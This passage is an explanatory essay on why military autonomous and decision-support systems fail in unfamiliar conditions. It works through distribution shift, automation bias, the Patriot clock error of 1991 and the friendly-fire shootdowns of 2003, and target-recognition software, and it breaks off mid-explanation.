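# Why military autonomy fails in unfamiliar conditions, and what that has meant for its deployment and regulation

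## How a system that passes its tests can fail in combat

Military autonomy is the use of software to do or guide wartime tasks that people once did unaided, such as steering a vehicle, classifying an object on a radar screen, choosing a target or timing a shot. Armed forces have fielded such software for decades, and many now add machine learning to it. All of it relies on assumptions about the battlefield that engineers programmed or trained into it. When the battlefield doesn't match those assumptions, a system that did well in trials can attack the wrong object or miss its intended target.

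The systems fall into three groups, according to who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is the Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s. It is a loitering munition, a drone that stays in the air until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Harpy homes in on radar signals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes it as an early autonomous weapon with simple and predictable tracking.

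A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a human has selected. With the Bumblebee drone in Ukraine, for example, a person picks the target and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is narrow. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), an operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" does not count as a selected group.

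A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets, classifications or plans, but it does not fire weapons and leaves the decision to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes such systems as tools that inform human decision-making. The American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003, though this comparison measures labour, not accuracy.

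### What a model takes for granted

Each of these systems contains a model, meaning the rules or learned statistical patterns that turn sensor readings or other data into a classification, prediction or recommendation. In a hand-written model, an engineer states the rule, for example that an object is a missile if it exceeds a certain speed, descends in a certain way and does not answer an identification signal. In machine learning, engineers instead collect labelled examples, such as many thousands of images marked "tank" or "truck", and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule is whatever pattern separated the labels in those examples, and it may depend on the season or the background as much as on the vehicle.

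Hand-written rules also depend on assumptions about the enemy. The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in the 1980s, when he resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated missile defence. As the political scientist Jon Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Parnas argued that programmers cannot write fire-control software without assuming certain characteristics of enemy weapons. Those assumptions determine how the software recognises a target, how often it samples the sensor and what it filters out as noise. If the enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day of battle, Parnas argued, the software is likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors".

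In a machine-learning system, the assumptions come from the training data instead of being written into the code. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), gaps in that data reappear as gaps in the system's behaviour. These gaps are harder to find than faulty assumptions in code, because a reviewer can read a speed threshold and ask whether an enemy aircraft might exceed it, but cannot read a list of assumptions off the millions of numbers in a trained network.

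### Distribution shift

The most familiar source of failure is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers built or tested a model and those in which soldiers use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) breaks it down mathematically in terms of the input x, such as an image, and the correct label y.

- In covariate shift the inputs p(x) change, for instance because the light is different. A tank is still a tank, but it looks darker.
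- In label shift the mix of labels p(y) changes, while each kind of object looks as it did before, so p(x|y) is constant. A radar post prepared for a sky full of missiles finds itself under a sky full of friendly aircraft.
- In concept shift the inputs stay the same and their meaning p(y|x) changes. Last month the pick-up trucks on a certain road carried fighters, and this month they carry refugees.

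A covariate shift, which is a change in the mix of inputs, can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the model is unchanged and nothing has broken. A hypothetical classifier labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in smoke. The army's test set is 90% clear air and 10% smoke, so the classifier scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5% and passes. In a battle with 30% clear air and 70% smoke, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5%. Each ten-point fall in the share of clear air lowers accuracy by 5.5 points.

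The 89.5% figure was correct only for a particular mixture of air. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the operating conditions are part of the claim a test supports, and cannot be added afterwards as a caveat. Developers of driverless cars already specify the roads, weather and traffic for which their results hold. American military practice is less consistent. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's core instructions on software testing are less specific about evaluation in changing environments, and that supplementary guidance has to fill the gap.

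Brittleness, a sharp loss of performance after a modest change in conditions, is harder to anticipate than an obvious obstacle such as smoke, because a person might dismiss the change as irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how adjusting a system to pass its trials can make it more brittle. Suppose that engineers train a model on landscapes from around the world but field-test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each trial. The adjustments fit it ever more closely to Europe, and it may then do badly in the tropics even though the training data included them.

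The model's output also won't reliably show that it is failing. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each output, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that these scores can also fail under distribution shift. The invented classifier might label vehicles in smoke with the same high confidence as before and be wrong more often than right. Separate monitoring software can check for unfamiliar inputs, but a late alarm is of little use when a drone is seconds from impact. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) judges such detectors on their delay as well as on whether they detect the shift.

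### Deception, interaction and the operator

The smoke in the example might come from burning fields or from an enemy who has noticed when the weapon misses. Deliberate deception can produce the same statistical mismatch as bad weather, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the weapon performs worst, so the average score is no longer a useful guide. If the enemy can keep the whole battlefield in smoke, the relevant score is 40%.

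Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that an opponent "will go beyond the training set", with tactics that sensors struggle to detect, aims that planners did not anticipate, or false data inserted into the training process. Developers of underwater listening systems may have little relevant data to prepare with. According to *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), someone who wants to avoid recognition may transmit with signal settings absent from the training data, in waters where nobody has made recordings, and several such differences may occur together. Existing tests often try one difference at a time. Collecting more data helps a system cope with the weather, but an enemy can adapt in response.

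Failure can also arise between components that each work as specified. Suppose the invented classifier is connected to a digital map. Its designers let it return a best guess for every vehicle because they assume somebody downstream will check. The map's designers plot every label as a confirmed contact because they assume the classifier withholds doubtful ones. Each product passes its own tests, but together they show a 40% guess as a red symbol marking a confirmed contact. Parnas thought that no human mind could fully grasp the conditions that such interactions produce. The journalist Kelsey Atherton draws a similar lesson in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which starts from the Patriot air-defence battery that shot down a British jet in 2003. Testing the parts separately will not expose this kind of fault, though testing the whole system might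 if the trials happen to include the right combination of conditions.

Militaries usually say that a human operator will catch the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. According to Brookings, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's studies of the 2003 Patriot incidents, concluded that people are very poor at the monitoring and intervention this role demands. This is partly because of experience. An operator who has seen the classifier be right 19 times out of 20 in clear air has good reason to trust it, and keeps trusting it in smoke.

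*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that operators struggle to verify the software's recommendations independently under time pressure, and that the software has structured the choice before any human takes part. A commander who must choose among five suggested targets may check each one carefully without considering any that the software left out.

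### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty. Later writers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can list the outcomes or their probabilities in advance.

So far, the smoke example is a case of risk, because somebody knew that smoke mattered and measured the classifier's performance in it. A commander who expects a battle with 30% clear air can calculate the 56.5% beforehand and decide not to bring the weapon. It would be a case of deep uncertainty if nobody had thought to test the classifier in smoke. Lindsay applies this distinction to combat in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that fighting involves more than assigning probabilities to known variables, because the people involved do not always know which variables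 matter.

An adaptive enemy makes this situation common. Planners can use weather records to estimate how often there will be fog, but they have no such record for a countermeasure that the enemy will devise after watching the weapon work and will hide until it is ready. The better the weapon does, the stronger the enemy's reason to devise one, so past success is weak evidence of future success. Lindsay also notes that machine learning suits tasks in which the pattern to be learned changes slowly, yet many people expect AI to speed up war. If they are right, the weapons will reduce the stability they need to work.

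Testing can convert some of this uncertainty into risk by revealing problems that nobody had thought to list. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2026) argues from driverless cars that only real-world trials do this well. She warns that developers who rely on simulation alone could miss latent failures with catastrophic results, since a simulation contains only what its designers put in. But Waymo, the robotaxi company, needed years and millions of miles of driving data, and its cars still run only in limited, carefully mapped places, as Transformer notes. An army cannot collect comparable data on a war that has not yet happened.

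Not everything in war is deeply uncertain. Hills stay in place, and a supply depot's demand for fuel follows a routine. Lindsay grants that no war is completely unconstrained and that military information systems work well when organisations apply settled procedures to stable problems. Some autonomous systems should therefore succeed, and it would count against the theory if none did.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgment

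*Prediction and Judgment*, an influential article in *International Security* by the economist Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), examines why there are so few stable problems. It starts from the economics of complements, which are goods used together. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction needs. Both may be scarcer in war than in commerce.

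Goldfarb and Lindsay use their terms more narrowly than most people do. In the 2020 essay that preceded the article, they split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available information, such as recognising a truck in a blurred image. Judgment means deciding what the outcomes are worth. Whether to hit that truck while it stands beside a clinic is a question of judgment, which more images of trucks cannot settle.

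The essay then sorts military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is. Logistics has plenty of data and agreed goals, so machines do well. Strategy has little data and contested goals, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines need to work together. The remaining combination, a goal that is easy to state but little data, is the dangerous one, and the essay places targeting errors there. An order as clear as "destroy enemy tanks" can seem ready to automate even when few images exist of those tanks in that terrain and under that camouflage.

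This argument rests on concepts and examples, so it indicates where problems should appear but gives no error rates. Its premise about data also holds more in some wars than in others, since a long war with constant drone video yields far more training material than a short one, at least until the enemy changes its habits. Lindsay later compared war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had listed as favouring machine learning, and found nearly all of them hard to meet. The exception was tolerance for error, since commanders already accept that some bombs miss, though they tolerate much less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

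### The comparison with human error

The main reply is that people also fail in conditions that are new to them. Soldiers new to a country misread what they see, and tired soldiers misread even familiar situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite targeting errors and prisoner abuse in Iraq and Afghanistan as lapses of human judgment. The ICRC insists that software must support human decisions and never replace them, but it accepts that well-designed decision support may help reduce civilian harm. A score of 56.5% in smoke is therefore not enough to condemn a system without knowing what a person would have scored in the same smoke.

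For comparison, a human gunner in the invented example correctly identifies 85% of vehicles in clear air and 60% in smoke.

| Share of clear air | Classifier | Human gunner |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the test set) | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| two-thirds | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 30% (the battle) | 56.5% | 67.5% |
| none | 40% | 60% |

The machine outscores the gunner in the trial but does worse in battle, and the two score equally when the air is clear in two-thirds of cases. If the gunner had scored only 30% in smoke, the machine would have scored higher in every row. The principle therefore favours neither side in advance, but it requires evaluators to test both under the same conditions. It also requires them to test the pair together, because an operator who defers to the classifier adds little to its score.

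Even a fair comparison of averages does not show that a thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake at the same time, while gunners' mistakes vary from person to person. A gunner may also notice that something is wrong and hold fire, although Hawley's findings suggest that the same person would be less likely to do so when supervising a machine. Transformer reports that weapons like the Bumblebee are currently less accurate than skilled humans, but that comparison does not show whether the gap widens or narrows when conditions change.

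## The Patriot missile in 1991 and 2003

In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. The Patriot used no machine learning in either war. Engineers had written its rules by hand, so investigators could read them afterwards and work out which assumption had failed.

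### How a battery tracks and fires

A Patriot battery has a ground radar, a crewed control station, and eight launchers. Usually six batteries make up a battalion, whose command post coordinates them. This description comes from *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report on the 1991 failure by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

The radar sends out pulses, and each echo gives an object's position at one moment. A series of positions makes a track, from which the software calculates altitude, speed and direction. It compares the track with stored profiles of threats, such as ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's own. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. If the track fits a missile profile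 and no reply comes, the software classifies the object as a hostile missile.

The crew's role in an engagement depends on the operating mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, a memoir of more than 35 years' work on the system, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system even though a crew is watching. Hawley objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because the crew can halt an engagement but has few ways to influence how the software decides.

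Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, in a war where the tolerance for mistakes would have been very high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when Patriot faced ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of an interception.

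### The clock error at Dhahran

Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected each battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities against Scud ballistic missiles, which fly at about Mach 5. On 25 February 1991, the battery assigned to protect the air base at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

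The failure arose in a step called range gating. After the radar first detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where it should appear next and processes only the echoes from that region, the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms the Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long.

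One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer has to cut it short. Cutting it after 23 binary places gives 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 0.0000000954 seconds and matches GAO's figures. The error builds up as the system keeps running.

1. In 100 hours there are 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 tenths.
2. Multiplying 3,600,000 by the error in each tenth gives about 0.343 seconds.
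3. GAO's distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second, so the gate is off by 0.3433 × 2,000 = 687 metres.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The text of the same report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, which would make the final shift 575 metres. Either shift was too large for Patriot to track the Scud. Army officials told GAO that tracking failed once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours, and by 100 hours the shift was about 250%. The radar searched the wrong patch of sky, and the battery never fired.

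The Army had the information to predict this. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders declined to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the error grows in proportion to time, officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from that figure with simple arithmetic. They did not, because they assumed that other crews weren't running their systems continuously for eight hours.

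They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, rebooting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The original designers may not have foreseen a four-day run, but from 11 February the risk could be calculated, and the crew needed only to be told how many hours they could run the system before rebooting it.

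The clock error explains why the battery held its fire, but launching on time might not have saved the soldiers, because it is unclear how often Patriots hit Scuds. The Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47, then cut its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), which also cites a later GAO figure of 9% and an Israeli figure of 2%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the dispute eight years after the war.

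### The three incidents of 2003

Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The two crews that shot down jets did not believe they were firing at aircraft.

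Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It appeared on a Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, lists the classification rule among several causes. Programmers had based the rule on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, which made it broad enough to include a jet beginning its descent. The inquiry board thought the rule should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

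Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit display did not reveal, so it could not answer encrypted Mode 4 queries. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission, so the missing codes may have made no difference that night. The board still counted them as a contributory factor.

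The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder with a fuller picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

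The American inquiry attributed more of the error to the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other crew had mistaken the Tornado for. It damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one and had done the right thing.

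Navy pilots were also worried. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk, named American Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last email home. On 2 April, a Patriot killed him near Karbala as he returned from a mission.

Accounts of that engagement conflict. In Hawley's version, commanders had reacted to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone had checked the target again and readied a launcher. On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher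 to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type with its own seeker. The seeker switched on near the target's predicted position, detected no missile there and homed in on White's aircraft.

In Central Command's account, two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command post then ordered two missiles launched. A later study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, describes an operator who approved the software's recommendation without checking it independently. In both accounts, someone meant to fire but was acting on a false track, whereas if Hawley is right, nobody on the ground meant to fire at that moment.

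The agreement between the batteries may have been very weak evidence of a real missile. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their overlapping pulses could create false missile tracks. If each of two batteries reports a false missile once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million. If the same interference causes both errors, the figure stays at one in 1,000, and the second report raises confidence without making a real missile any more likely.

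### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The classification errors were rare, but so many friendly aircraft were flying that even rare errors were enough to cause friendly fire. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, a ratio it rounds to 4,000 to 1.

Suppose that Patriot detects all nine missiles and wrongly classifies one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. It would then raise 50 alarms, nine for missiles and 41 for friendly sorties. Only 18% of its alarms would be real, even though it classified 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly.

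| False alarms per friendly sortie | False targets | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

The bottom row shows the actual result, in which Patriots engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly jets. Hawley therefore counts two fratricides in 11 engagements. Ding's figure of three in 12 includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where they would land. Counting those as real targets moves the break-even point to one false alarm in 2,733 sorties, which is still a demanding standard.

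The software's error rate must have been worse than the bottom row shows, because crews did not fire at every false track. In an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery, described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. There were also far more chances for mistakes than there were flights. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries. If each had observed every sortie once, they would have made some 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes.

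Patriot's designers and trainers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. In an attack with 500 missiles and 5,000 friendly sorties, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce five false targets alongside 500 real ones, so a crew that trusted the screen would be right 99% of the time. In Iraq, where real missiles were much rarer relative to friendly sorties, the same false-alarm rate would have made four out of five targets false. This change in the proportion of real targets is called label shift, and the operators could have allowed for it only if somebody had told them how rare real missiles were.

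The automation did work against its intended targets. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. They were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, although the need to intercept them at high altitude, in case they carried chemical warheads, made the task harder. A stricter threshold would have reduced the danger to aircraft but might have let a missile through.

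### Hawley on trust and training

Hawley blames the way the Army prepared its crews. He argues that the Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the Army complacent, and that it went on to use automatic mode with less experienced crews who had less training. That training consisted largely of rote drills and covered little about false alarms. Crews then spent long stretches watching a screen on which nothing happened. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that it is possible. He attributes the failures partly to automation bias, which he sees as something the Army taught rather than a weakness of particular soldiers.

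In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. A senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 incidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army also knew about specific faults. *Myths of Automation Part 2*, by Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, reports that known causes of misclassification were not corrected in software upgrades or covered in operator training or crew procedures. Hawley admits that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than how many there will be or when.

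It is less certain that good training would have saved the Tornado. Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have done much with so little time and no working IFF. The British board was more hopeful because it believed the software would probably have corrected itself after a short delay. A crew that had practised on false alarms might have waited, but it would have risked being killed if the missile was real, and the rules of engagement allowed it to fire.

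### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow attributes the problem to the structure of the technology. Some systems are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody can fully anticipate, and tightly coupled, meaning one event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Tight coupling calls for central control, but because the system is complex, people on the spot who understand what is happening also need to make decisions. An organisation can't fully provide both, so Perrow concludes that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually.

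The loss of the F/A-18 fits well. Interference created a track, an ambiguous order released a launcher, the automatic mode fired it, and the interceptor's seeker found a real aircraft where the software had predicted a missile that did not exist. If Hawley's account is correct, the standby rule that commanders had added for safety contributed to the next accident. The Tornado fits less well, because an overly broad profile, a broken transponder and missing codes are ordinary faults that people could have found one at a time.

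High-reliability theory is based on organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control. Its proponents credit these organisations' habits of deferring to experienced operators, studying small failures and staying wary when things go well. Hawley uses both theories, calling the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents and also saying that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation. The two theories are hard to combine because, if such accidents are inevitable, better habits can only make them rarer.

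### Ding on software acquisition

Ding thinks both theories start too late, after the military has put the system into service. He traces accidents back to the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and soldiers try the result only near the end. By then changes are slow and expensive. He expects this to cause accidents in three ways: the displays confuse their users, nobody discovers how soldiers will really use the system, and known dangers stay in place because it is too late to remove them.

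His best evidence on Patriot is that the dangers were already known. Operational tests had shown that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but no one corrected the fault or added it to operator training. Many exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode 4 identification, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Neither problem was a surprise interaction of the kind Perrow's theory describes, and crew training could not have compensated for a transponder that did not respond.

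Ding also cites Dhahran as support for his theory. He argues that the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, misunderstood how soldiers used the system, and that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the failure. GAO's account supports the first claim better than the second. The Patriot office changed its software six times during the conflict and quickly released a fix for the clock, five days after receiving the Israeli data. But it failed to tell crews to reboot every few hours, the sort of lapse that high-reliability organisations are supposed to catch.

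Ding applies the argument to three other cases. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had pressed for a display of how fast altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings and calculate the change themselves during combat. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, and ten sailors died, after its crew lost track of which station controlled the steering. The ship used a touch-screen system that the Navy had modernised without consulting its own human-factors specialists. Ding contrasts these cases with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, when the Air Force's planning software began to fail under the number of flights. Its developers were in constant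 contact with the users and repaired it within 12 hours.

Ding's comparison rests on only one successful airlift, and he acknowledges that a fault there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch. He also describes the waterfall as the military's usual method. If so, most American military software was developed this way, including software that never caused an accident and the software in the Patriots that intercepted nine Iraqi missiles. His theory is therefore better at explaining why known faults persisted than at predicting which systems will fail. It explains more of the Tornado's loss than of the F/A-18's, where he grants that the false track would have been hard to discover during development.

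### What the Army changed

The standby rule, the first response to the Tornado's loss, did not prevent the next shootdown. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in that war, but Hawley credits luck as much as the new restriction, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles and getting permission often takes longer than a missile takes to arrive.

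The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connecting the batteries to a shared picture of the air and giving operators more control. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Pentagon later wrote a directive on autonomous weapons that aims to limit such unintended engagements. The crew's displays improved more slowly. An undated Defense News report on Patriot's modernisation describes a new operator display as the first new look in decades.

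The Army's manual now requires crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, as Brookings notes, while engagements of ballistic and anti-radiation missiles typically remain automatic. That rule would not by itself have saved either jet, because it protects aircraft only if the software identifies them as aircraft. The software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile near the F/A-18, so both would have fallen under the automatic procedure.

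Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators how to question a classification. It did not substantially lengthen that training, and it still reassigned people before they became expert. In 2017 he reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when the test departed from its script and the operators faced something they had not practised.

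## Software that recognises targets in images

Software that recognises targets in images does not have hand-written rules that investigators can read, as Patriot does, so engineers find its mistakes mainly by testing it on more images.

Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies military objects in images or other sensor data. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The software's model multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers to produce a score for each label, such as "tank" or "truck". Before training, the scores are close to random. As training fits the model to labelled examples, the early layers usually come to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later layers to combinations, such as wheels beneath a long tube.

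Those wheels are visible from the side, but the missile launcher looks like a narrow rectangle from directly above. A person who knows what a launcher is can imagine it from another angle, but the model may not have learned to connect the two views unless its training images included both.

### Why combat images are scarce and skewed

Armed forces have plenty of images, but most show the same kinds of scene. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Cummings, the engineer who compared weapons with driverless cars, said that software becomes brittle when its training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. A military may have vast amounts of overhead drone and satellite footage but very little from other angles, because nobody needed it on the battlefield. Driverless-car companies can fill such gaps by sending out a car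 to photograph more pedestrians, but it is much harder to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

Existing footage may also be unusable. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video, started with several years of old recordings that its team could not integrate with current systems. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told The Wire China that the military volunteers who first labelled the images were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Labelling remains expensive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image models in 2023, has a $700 million contract for it.

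In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) contrasts this with Waymo's latest dataset, which contains over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled.

### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had performed well with data from one sensor, which showed a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. With data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One.

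The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured success rate, though people often describe the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Air Force Times later gave 25% as the program's score in real conditions, but Simpson had described a test on a second kind of sensor data.

Defense One's report does not give the program's name, the number of images, the scoring method or the accuracy on the original data. A score of 25% could mean two correct answers out of eight or 2,000 out of 8,000. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change lowered the accuracy.

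Simpson was more worried by the confidence than by the errors. Many classifiers produce such a figure by converting their scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose that a model has only three labels, "launcher", "truck" and "tank", and that an image of a crane receives scores of 5, 2 and 1. The usual conversion raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

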